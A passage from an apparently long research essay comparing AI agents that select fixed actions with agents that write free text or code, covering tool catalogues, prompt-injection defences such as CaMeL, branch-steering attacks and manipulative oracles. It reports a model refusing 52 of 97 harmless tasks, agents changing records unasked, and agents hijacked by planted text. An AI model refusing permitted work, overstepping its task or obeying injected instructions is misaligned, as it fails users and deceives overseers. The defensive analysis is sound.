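The best reply is to narrow the field with a series of questions. The hospital first asks whether the infections follow the room, the staff, a treatment or something else. The AI picks treatment. The hospital then lists every treatment on the ward's schedule, and the AI picks ultrasound scans. Finally, the hospital consults its purchasing records to list the 40 items used in those scans, and the AI picks the gel. Nobody had to suspect the gel, because the staff only needed categories that covered every possibility and records that already existed. Twenty yes-or-no questions can separate just over a million possibilities. The staff can also test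 the gel at the end instead of relying on the AI's answer.

The closest experiments give little direct support for this approach. Carro and colleagues' single adviser also had to answer questions, and accuracy didn't improve. In preliminary tests with one model, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions between rounds. But these experiments involved questioning an advocate who had to defend a fixed answer, which is probably harder than questioning a model that is trying to help.

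An early wrong answer misdirects the rest of the search, and the risk grows with every question. Asking the same question again may not help much. When the strongest models in Ku's study got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. It would be better to ask a different question that should lead to the same conclusion, such as whether the infections would stop if the ward changed its gel supplier.

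The overseer's questions can also contain mistakes. If the ward has two separate outbreaks, for example, asking for "the" source is misleading. When Suzgun and colleagues put subtle false premises into their news questions, models that had scored 88 to 96% on sound questions scored only 19 to 70%. The most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Each list should therefore include an option for saying that the question is mistaken, though models may be as reluctant to choose it as they are to choose "none of the above".

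Narrowing works for the gel because it was already in the purchasing records. It works less well for a new proof or a new drug design, which isn't in any record. The overseer could still get the proof or design by asking for it one letter at a time, but the AI would then be an author again.

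## What can an agent still do with a fixed set of tools?

An agent with a fixed set of tools can do nearly as much as one that writes its own programs if the tools are general and let it fill in the details. With narrow tools it does much worse. In a 2026 test on business software, agents with ready-made tool catalogues completed 33 to 39% of tasks, while the same models completed 73 to 79% when they could type commands into a terminal. About half of the gap arose because the catalogues had no tool for the job.

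These results probably understate how much useful work is lost when an agent can only select, because almost every agent that people describe as limited to its tools still writes the text it passes to them.

### From buttons to a terminal

A tool has a name, a description and arguments, which are the values the model must supply when it calls the tool. For example, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that had a tool called edit_file. Its main arguments are the file's location, the text to replace and the new text. After each call, the software that makes the edit sends back a message about the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

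The arguments a tool accepts determine how much the agent authors. If a tool takes no arguments, the agent can only choose when to call it. In an example from text adventure games in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025), the prompt lists the valid actions and the model must reply with the number of one of them, so it only selects.

Some tools take their arguments from fixed lists, such as an order number and one of five delivery statuses. An agent using such a tool is still selecting, because the tool is equivalent to a large panel of buttons. But edit_file accepts any new text, including an entire program.

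A terminal, where the agent types commands to the computer's operating system, has the largest free slot of all. It counts as one tool with one main argument, but the command can be a program of any length. An agent with a single terminal can therefore author programs, while an agent with 80 buttons can only select among them, so the number of tools is a poor measure of how restricted an agent is.

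Nearly all coding agents are authors by this standard. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies them by their source code and finds tools for reading, searching, editing and executing in every agent whose model directs the work. One agent also has a tool for requesting wider permissions during a task, so even the limits on what it can do may change.

### The same tasks with a catalogue and with a terminal

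*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compares different kinds of access to the same software. The three platforms were ServiceNow, where companies handle IT requests; GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code; and ERPNext, which covers accounts, stock and staff records. The 729 tasks were fairly simple, such as ordering a laptop, sorting a list of incidents or creating an invoice. A program determined whether each task had succeeded by checking the state of the platform or the agent's final answer.

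Four models attempted every task: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each worked as three kinds of agent. The catalogue agent had a set of ready-made tools for the platform, the web agent used a browser, and the terminal agent wrote commands and short programs. The terminal agent mostly sent requests to the platform's API, the interface that other programs use to interact with the platform.

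The table gives the range over the four models.

| Tasks | Tools in the catalogue | Success with the catalogue | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (330) | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab (192) | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext (207) | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% |
| All (729) | | 32.9–39.2% | 72.7–78.7% |
| Only tasks the tools could in principle do (444) | | 51.6–60.0% | 72.7–78.8% |

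Agents limited to the 7 ERPNext tools scored 7 to 12 points below agents with a terminal, depending on the model, while those limited to the 83 ServiceNow tools scored 58 to 64 points below. The ERPNext tools are general. One creates a record of any type, such as a customer, an invoice or a project, and another lists the fields of a given record type. Each ServiceNow tool does one thing to one kind of record. Fifteen manage software projects and 12 edit workflows. Another 11 deal with the catalogue of products that staff can order. They can list the products, describe them and move them between categories, but none of them can place an order.

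Ninety of the ServiceNow tasks were orders, and the catalogue agent completed none of them with any model. When asked to order an iPad Pro, it found the product but had no way to buy it, so it filed a support ticket. The catalogue also had no tools for reading dashboard charts, for acting as another user, or for records of hardware and technical problems. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 needed a tool that didn't exist. General tools can have gaps too. ERPNext's seven could create, read and update records but not delete them, which ruled out ten tasks.

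An agent without the right tool should ideally stop and report the problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a test for this that removes the tools a task depends on and checks whether the agent gives up. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. The rest suggest that an agent can sometimes complete a task without the removed tools.

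The ServiceNow agents found such a route on 12 tasks. Their catalogue of 83 narrow tools included one for creating "script includes", which are pieces of code that run on the platform's own servers. The agents used it to write programs that fetched data no other tool could reach. The catalogue was less restrictive than it looks because this tool's free-form input could hold a program.

### What remained when the right tool existed

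Bechard and colleagues also compared results on just the 444 tasks for which every kind of agent had suitable tools. Averaged over the four models, the gap between catalogue and terminal agents shrank from 39 points to 19, so missing tools account for about half of the original gap.

Most of the rest seems to come from tools with too few arguments. The ServiceNow tool for reporting an incident accepts only a handful of fields, while the platform accepts dozens, so the agent can't finish a task that requires a field the tool leaves out. The effect was severe on form-filling tasks. Tools existed for 30 of the 50 forms, but the catalogue agent completed only about one of the 50 on average, while the terminal agent completed 89%.

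This is another coverage failure, because the list contains a tool with the right name but no version of it does what the task needs. Checking only whether each task has a matching tool therefore overestimates coverage.

To find out whether the terminal made the difference, the researchers built a fourth agent with a single tool. The tool sends one request to the platform's API, and the model supplies the request's type, address and contents. This agent had no terminal, files or documentation. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 79.2% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for the terminal agent and 39.2% for the catalogue agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 73.5%, 72.7% and 32.9%. With Opus, it cost $0.25 per task, compared with $1.22 for the terminal agent.

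This agent had only one tool, the fewest of any agent in the study. But the tool let the agent write the address and contents of any request the platform accepts, and this recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The researchers expect a terminal to do better on jobs that involve many records, because one short program can update them all, while this tool needs a separate call for each.

The web agent also completed most of its tasks, 69 to 80%, with a few general tools. It had 21, for actions such as clicking, typing and opening pages. A click is a choice among the links and buttons that the page's designers provided, so much of this work was selection, in long chains of small steps. The agent wasn't limited to selection, though, because it could type anything into a form, and two of the tools ran code it had written.

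Being able to write any program doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete every task either. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right request and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. It completed none of the ten tasks of this kind, while the web agent had a 95% success rate.

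### Better models gain little from a narrow catalogue

The researchers repeated the test with two smaller open-weight models. With the catalogues, Qwen-3.6-27B completed 31.9% of tasks, only 5 points below the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a terminal, it completed 54.5%, 23 points below Gemini. We would expect the gap to be narrower with the catalogues when tool coverage is the main limit, since even a strong model can't call a tool that isn't there.

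The catalogue agents were also unreliable on tasks they could sometimes do. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types, each with ten versions that differed in details such as names and dates. The catalogue agent did not complete all ten versions of any type, with any model. The terminal agent completed all ten for between 9 and 46% of the types, which is still a poor record for automating routine jobs without supervision.

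The catalogues made agents a little less likely to try to change records unasked. On tasks that only required looking something up, the catalogue agent tried to change a record in 2 of 466 runs and the terminal agent in 9 of 465. This is separate from whether fixed actions make an agent safer against attack.

### How far to trust the result

Bechard and colleagues used popular catalogues unchanged. The configuration file for the ServiceNow catalogue lists 93 tools, but 11 don't work because nobody wrote the code behind them. The GitLab catalogue has 26 more tools that are off by default, and some of the tasks needed them. A company that built a catalogue for its own most common tasks would surely do better than 33 to 39%. At the extreme, it could write one tool for each task and cover all the tasks it had thought of, but only those.

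All the researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms. The company presumably likes the conclusion that agents should use a platform's API directly, and the catalogue that did worst was an outside developer's for ServiceNow. But the terminal agent also beat the catalogue agent on the other two platforms with every model, and the researchers have published their tasks and code. A smaller concern is that the terminal agent's instructions for ServiceNow included worked examples of filtering and sorting records, which may have helped it.

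The experiment is also weak evidence about pure selection, because the catalogue agents could write anything in the arguments. They would have scored lower without that freedom, though perhaps not by much on these tasks. A request to create a user normally includes the name and email address, which a selector could copy. It would have more trouble with a task such as summarizing a complaint in an incident report, because the request wouldn't contain the wording of the summary.

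### Named tools for coding agents

Some studies of coding agents seem to show the opposite, that ready-made tools help. Fan and colleagues tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one setting, the agent had only a terminal for working on files. In the other, it also had named tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages.

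| Model | SWE-bench, named tools and terminal | SWE-bench, terminal only | Terminal-Bench, named tools and terminal | Terminal-Bench, terminal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The named tools more than doubled the smallest model's success rate. Without them, it kept trying to call tools from its training, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its runs ended after it had called a tool that didn't exist. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only a terminal, and at roughly half the cost on SWE-bench, because it could combine several operations in one command. Neither setup was consistently better for Mistral. On SWE-bench, a third of its terminal-only runs ended before it had edited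 any file, compared with about 1% with the named tools.

This experiment tests whether adding convenient tools to a terminal helps, not whether those tools can replace the terminal. Both agents could run any command, and the named tools for writing and editing files also accept free text. The named tools automatically checked edited code for errors, which may explain part of the benefit. Still, the results suggest that a fixed set of actions helps a model that isn't good at writing the commands it needs, and that this benefit tends to disappear as models improve.

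In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took the named tools away from two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. In the strictest setting, the agent had only one tool, which ran code. On 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs, this changed each agent's success rate by less than 3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

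The cost did change. With only the code tool, Claude Code was 24.6% cheaper on the computing tasks than with the cheapest alternative, and Codex was 19.9% cheaper on the repairs. The other two differences could be due to chance: Codex was 6.7% cheaper on the computing tasks, and Claude Code was 14.4% more expensive on the repairs, where it had to write a small program for every edit. The comparison is weaker for Codex because it has no setting for switching off its editing tool. The researchers could only tell it not to use the tool, and it almost always obeyed.

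*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing six sets of tools for coding agents. Agents that acted by running code did about as well as the others, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token costs.

Yang and colleagues' study shows that the named tools were redundant, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without writing, because all of its agents could write and run programs in every setting. Even the agent with only one tool kept the one with the largest free slot, so its results don't show that restriction does no harm.

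### When a list of actions helps

In some environments, a list of permitted actions helps an agent a great deal without reducing the work it can do. ALFWorld is a simulated house in which an agent does chores by typing commands such as "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without a list of the commands that would work at that moment. In a single try, it completed 11.5% of chores with the list and 0.02% without it. In 64 tries per chore, it completed 56.2% at least once with the list and 1.1% without it.

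The list helps because the simulator accepts only certain commands in a certain form, and the model couldn't guess them. Without the list, 98% of its steps did nothing. With the list, 63% still did nothing, because the model had to type out its command and often typed one that didn't work. A mask that allowed only the listed commands, or a system that had the model pick a command by number, should remove these failures, though the model could still choose badly.

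Models that have practised in the environment need the list less. As a control, the researchers trained one version of the model with rewards assigned by coin flip. It completed 87.2% of chores within 64 tries with the list and 74.1% without it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model learning noughts and crosses reached an average score of 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves and 0.45 when it didn't.

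These lists contain every action the environment accepts, so the agent loses nothing by choosing from them. A ServiceNow catalogue, by contrast, leaves out many requests that the platform accepts. A list is therefore likely to help when it describes limits that already exist, but to reduce what the agent can do when it adds new ones.

### Taking actions off the list

An agent sometimes does better with fewer actions to choose from. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments in which some mistakes can't be undone. In certain tasks, selecting the test object before the thermometer can end the experiment at once. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model study failed and successful attempts and propose rules to prevent such mistakes. A program turned each rule into an action mask, which removes an action from the list for as long as the rule forbids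 it.

The masks, which remove rule-breaking actions from the model's options, cut the share of ScienceWorld attempts that broke a rule from 70% to 0% and raised the average score by about 10 points. In WebShop, a simulated online store, violations fell from 40% to 1% and scores rose by 8 points. When the same rules were given as advice in the prompt instead, 70% of the ScienceWorld attempts and 39% of the WebShop attempts still broke them. Masking the action and also telling the model why gave the best results.

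A bad mask can do a lot of harm by removing the action the agent needs. An early WebShop rule, which the model had based only on failures, would have interfered with 61.4% of successful attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested each proposed rule against records of past attempts and rejected those that blocked too many useful actions. They also tested AgentSpec, an existing system that checks actions against rules fixed in advance. In ALFWorld, an agent with AgentSpec completed 33.6% of chores, compared with 85.1% for an agent with no guard.

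Masks also prevent only mistakes that their rules can describe. *MetaAct* uses six types of rules, such as "do this before that" and "don't repeat an action that had no effect". An agent that picks the wrong product in WebShop for a reason these rules don't cover will still buy it.

### Robots that pick skills and robots that run code

Robotics researchers faced the same trade-off a few years earlier. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, a nearly pure selector. The robot had 551 skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple", and a language model chose among them without writing instructions of its own.

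SayCan gave each skill two scores. The language model estimated how likely the skill's description was as the next step towards the user's request, and a separate model estimated the chance that the robot could carry out the skill from where it was. The software chose the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in sight. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 from the language model but only a 0.1 chance of success, for a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The software then scores all the skills again, and continues until the highest-scoring option is to stop.

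Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% and successfully carried out 74%. Ahn and colleagues considered the range of available skills its main limitation. To move a cup 10 centimetres to the left, the robot needs a skill for moving cups by that distance, and training a separate skill for every distance would be impractical.

*Code as Policies*, by Liang, Huang and colleagues, appeared later the same year and let the language model write short programs to control the robot. To move the cup, the program looks up the cup's position, subtracts 10 centimetres from one coordinate and calls a function that moves objects. Other programs can use the same functions to put blocks in a line or repeat an action until something changes, which would otherwise take many separate skills.

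Writing code let the model handle many more tasks by combining small functions in new ways, but its programs could still only call the functions that engineers had supplied for seeing and moving. A robot with no function for pouring can't pour, however clever its program is. The ServiceNow results follow the same pattern. A general request tool beat 83 narrow ones, but even the terminal couldn't switch users.

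Later, in *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues had a model control a robot arm directly. At each step, the model produced a short string of numbers that set things like the arm's change of position and the grip of its hand. Each number comes from a list of at most 256 values. These values are fixed in advance, like a vocabulary of tokens, but nobody has checked the resulting movement.

Wang, Xie and colleagues combined writing with reuse in *Voyager* (2023), in which a language model played the video game Minecraft by writing programs. When a program worked, the system stored it in a library so the model could call it again later.

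Bechard and colleagues tried something similar by giving their terminal agent a folder for notes on procedures that had worked. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and the average cost of a task fell from $0.56 to $0.38. By the end, it had written 38 files, mostly about quirks such as a field that does the opposite of what its name suggests. In principle, a person could check such files and give them to a selector as its list of options. This would be an easy way to get tools for tasks people actually request. The agents in these experiments, however, could still write something new whenever nothing in the library fitted.

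## What security do pre-approved actions buy, and at what cost?

Restricting an agent to pre-approved actions can guarantee that an outsider's text never makes it take any other action, whereas training a model to ignore such text only makes attacks rarer. But the strictest design, in which the model picks an action and never reads the result, suited only two of the ten applications that security researchers examined in 2025. Looser designs can do more, but they can let planted text change what the agent writes or which approved action it takes.

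### How outside text takes over an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to treat the material only as data. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in a web page, email or document, hoping that an AI will follow it as an instruction. An agent asked only to summarize the day's email might then use its owner's permissions to forward private messages to a stranger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible aims for attackers, such as skewing the agent's conclusions or using up its resources.

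Developers train models to resist these attacks, with partial success. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a lot if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%.

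Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with ones that the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. Some of the defences that did best against the fixed attacks, including a specially trained model, let through up to 50% of the revised ones.

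### Choosing an action without reading the result

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list. Ordinary software carries out the actions and sends the results to the user, but not to the model. In their example, a shop's chatbot has three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, directing the customer to the password settings, and directing the customer to the payment settings. The model won't see any text that someone has planted in the order record, though the customer might.

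Training changes how likely a model is to obey planted text it reads. The action-selector pattern keeps that text away from the model, so this likelihood no longer matters. An engineer can confirm this by inspecting the program that connects the model to its tools. The protection also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and for any model the operators switch to later. The evidence for trained resistance is mostly a record of failed attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such resistance to stay unreliable, and point out that doctored images still fool image-recognition systems after more than a decade of research.

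The guarantee doesn't cover the request, which the model has to read. A customer can write a malicious request, or unknowingly paste in text that somebody else planted. The list limits the damage, because the worst the model can do is pick the wrong approved action. That is harmless if the action opens a password page, but not if it cancels an order. The pattern also allows actions with free slots, such as blanks in a database query, which weaken the limit further.

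The pharmacy assistant follows the pattern as long as it reads only the customer's message. If it also read couriers' notes before choosing a reply, a planted note could change its choice, although the customer would still receive one of the 200 approved replies.

A selector that reads outside text can perform very well without guaranteeing security. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between two complete attempts at a task, since planted text may have hijacked one of them. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time, and the system completed 88% of tasks without an attack. But they didn't test attacks designed to fool the chooser, and the system fails whenever neither attempt completes the task.

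### Ten applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered how to secure ten kinds of agent, and the action-selector pattern applied to a file assistant and a shop chatbot.

The file assistant handles requests such as finding all tax-related PDF files and moving them into one folder. With a fixed list of commands, it is immune to anything planted in the files, because the model never reads them. But language models are good at recognizing a tax document from its contents, and this design doesn't use that ability. A programmer has to write a command that finds tax files some other way, perhaps by looking for "tax" in the file name, which would miss a scan called IMG_0412.pdf. The researchers conclude that the pattern shifts most of the work to whoever designs the commands and loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

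In the shop chatbot, the developers list the requests a customer might reasonably make. Software measures how similar each message is to the listed requests and carries out the one that matches. An attacker may be able to trigger the wrong match, but the shop will still only carry out a request its developers considered safe. The drawback is coverage failure, where the shop can't help a customer because nobody foresaw the request. For example, someone who asks whether a sofa will fit through a 75-centimetre door may get a refusal, even though the shop has the measurements.

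The other applications mostly need to read outside material or write something new. For these, the researchers propose five looser patterns. The table shows how many of the ten applications each pattern suits. Some applications suit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | What it allows | What an attacker can still affect | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks approved actions and never reads the results | The choice of action, through the request | 2 |
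| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps first, then uses results to fill in later steps | The contents of a step, such as the text of an email | 3 |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document | 3 |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the main model passes on its output without seeing it | The output passed on | 5 |
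| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside data arrives | The data the program handles | 2 |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Anything that an earlier step carried over from the request | 3 |

If a user asks an email assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague, a model using plan-then-execute commits in advance to reading the calendar and then emailing that colleague. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step, but it can change what the email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant loses little usefulness this way, because the right sequence of steps rarely depends on what the messages contain. A database agent loses more because it writes its query and analysis in advance and can't revise them if the results don't answer the question.

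Map-reduce lets the file assistant recognize documents again. One copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it concerns tax, and software moves the files that got a "yes". A malicious file can cause its own move to the wrong folder but can't affect the other files. The same approach works for product reviews and job applications. A model reads each review separately and marks it against fixed categories, such as "easy to use". A planted instruction can then achieve no more than a dishonest favourable review could, but someone has to choose the right categories beforehand.

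These designs still use a selector, but they put it where outside text enters the system. The model that reads this text can output only "yes" or "no", so it can't pass on an instruction. The main model never reads the text, so it can safely have more freedom.

The restriction hampers a coding agent more. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest version, the agent sees other people's software only as a list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. A planted instruction is unlikely to get through, but the agent also loses the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on.

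Two of the applications are medical. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines could show users only passages from the leaflet, like the quote-only systems described earlier, but a user could still prompt it to leave out a warning. A diagnosis service could have the model record a patient's symptoms on a form with no open-ended fields. If the form can describe the symptoms, this leaves no room for a planted instruction.

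### Tasks that change halfway through

Fixed plans seem to sacrifice little useful work on AgentDojo because few of its tasks require a change of plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 such tasks out of 97. Paying a bill, for example, doesn't require one, because the agent can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks in which the agent always learns something partway through that changes what it has to do. For example, it might find an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, which it should follow even though the instruction comes from an outsider. Defences that depend on an initial plan became much less useful on these tasks, including CaMeL, a 2025 code-then-execute system that had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still completing most tasks. Filters that remove suspicious text did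 even worse because they also removed the helpful instructions, and with some filters the agent could complete almost nothing.

Restrictions can also reduce useful work without improving security. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two of these defences, CaMeL and Progent, to agents that type commands into a terminal. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, reduced task completion by 64 to 75% for three of the four models with usable data. These results apply only to the adapted versions. One likely reason is that a terminal can run any program, so approving its use permits nearly any action.

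### Writing every branch in advance

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem especially unsuited to fixed plans, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model plan the whole task beforehand, including what to do in each situation that might come up. This planner sees the user's request but never the screen.

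Suppose the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester. In the plan's first step, a second model looks at the screen and describes it, but it can't change the plan. The software then checks whether the description matches a prediction in the plan, such as "a browser is open", and follows one branch if it does and another if it doesn't. If a browser is open, the next check might be whether it already shows a weather site. The software continues like this until the forecast appears or the branches run out.

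These plans are long. The table compares average plans for AgentDojo, where agents call well-defined tools, with plans for OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. NOVA is Foerster and colleagues' method of telling the planner to observe and check before acting.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Calls to tools | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
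| Branching points | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in an OSWorld plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given attempt, but they are still worth writing. On 60 tasks with three tries at each, plans from the basic instructions succeeded on 11 tasks, and NOVA's plans succeeded on 35.

"Pre-approved" here means only that an AI planner wrote all of these options before any outside text could influence it. This protects the user from outsiders, but not from a planner that makes mistakes or has aims of its own. A person could read each plan before it runs, but would have to check about 213 lines of code for every task. The system as a whole is an author. The model that reads the screen mostly selects, but it also supplies the position of each click, and a click can do anything from opening a menu to deleting a file.

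The quality of the plan mattered far more than the model reading the screen. The system completed 65 to 68% of the same 60 tasks within five tries with each of three very different screen-reading models. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5's plans succeeded on 12, while those of the two weakest planners succeeded on 4 each. Weak planners tended to leave out the branch the situation called for, which is another coverage failure.

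### What "57%" measures

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models. They tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without a defence in one try of at most 15 steps. With a pre-written plan and the same model reading the screen, the agent completed 62 of the 109 tasks (57%) at least once in five tries, and 31 (28%) in a single try.

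The 57% therefore compares five tries with one, and achieving it in practice would require somebody to tell which of the five succeeded. The single-try figure may slightly understate how well the defended agent does relative to the undefended one. The researchers chose the 109 tasks because the undefended agent had solved them, and it might not have solved all of them a second time. The 15-step limit also held the undefended agent back. It scored 37.7% on all of OSWorld, while the published score for the same model with 50 steps is 58.1%.

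The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, compares three tries with one. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. Without those tasks, and with one try each, the agent with a pre-written plan completed 15.0%, modestly below the undefended agent's 17.7%.

### Steering the choice between approved branches

An attacker who controls part of the screen may be able to mislead the model that reads it. The software then follows a branch that the planner meant for a different situation, or clicks in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and in their tests it sent agents to websites the attacker chose.

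This kind of attack needs no instruction. *PIArena* (2026) points out that a false statement can be enough when the attacker's aim resembles the user's task, and that defences designed to detect planted instructions don't help against such statements.

Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, one that compared the model's reading of the page with the page's underlying structure and another that added a second model's assessment. The checks flagged 6 of 10 attacks in one test and 5 of 10 in another, and raised false alarms on 4 and 3 of 17 harmless tasks. A different attack got past even the stronger check. CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as refusing to email a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Such rules are hard to apply to clicks, because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer.

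Pre-approving actions still has some security value when a model's judgement decides which branch runs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that good design at least reduces the model's role to narrow, well-defined questions, which are easier to study and defend. The plan also limits the harm an attacker can do, because the agent can't take an action that the plan doesn't contain. One false reading may be enough to send an agent to the wrong page, but to divert a payment, the attacker needs a user who has already asked for a payment and at least two false readings that fit together.

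### When secure agents work together

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent passes parts of a job to others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such a system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

Each agent treats the agent that sends it a request as its user, so it trusts the request. If the sender includes text from a web page, the receiving agent's planner reads that text as part of its trusted instructions, even though the sender handled it as untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has some user request that exposes it to this failure.

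The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and outside data. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction, which must not contain anything that came from a tool. The agent's plan can still use the outside data.

The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. The table shows how many of the 949 attacks on each model and set-up succeeded, and how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

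| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |

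On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so by crossing from one agent to another.

Stronger models generally lost less useful work. GPT-4.1 lost 54 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50, but GPT-5.5 lost 21 and Claude Fable 5 only 7. Fable's figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which it refused to do even though they were harmless. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points, Fable 5 lost 20 and the three weaker models lost 25 to 38. Most of that loss came from using CaMeL at all, and splitting the messages added only about 3 points on average.

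The models that lost the least useful work under the protection were also among those that needed it least in this test, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. That is a poor reason to drop the protection, because the attacks in this test were fixed in advance, and in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every model.

Most of the tasks failed because the agents had committed to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent learned that it needed an extra step only after a result came back. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The agent that had asked for the data carried on with its plan, which didn't include a check for substitutions.

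The guarantee also depends on the software that tracks where each piece of data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker, which builds on CaMeL's, can miss cases where outside data affects a value indirectly by determining which branch of the program runs. The current implementation may therefore not always enforce the guarantee they proved for the design.

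## Can a system that only selects still mislead people?

A system that only selects can mislead people by choosing which true statements they see. In recent field experiments, software that only reordered or selected other people's social media posts slightly changed users' political attitudes. A single open argument with an AI that can write changed opinions about three times as much as the largest change in those experiments. Taking away an AI's ability to write therefore seems to reduce its influence on readers a good deal but not eliminate it.

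### The case for a short list

Armstrong's oracle designs assume that the AI will manipulate people if it can. The confirmed selective oracle names one of 1,000 stocks and tries to get a low rank. Its operators don't have to define truth for it, because it can get a low rank only by picking well or by cheating. To prevent cheating, Armstrong wanted the operators to seal the machine off, answer none of its questions and reset it after each use.

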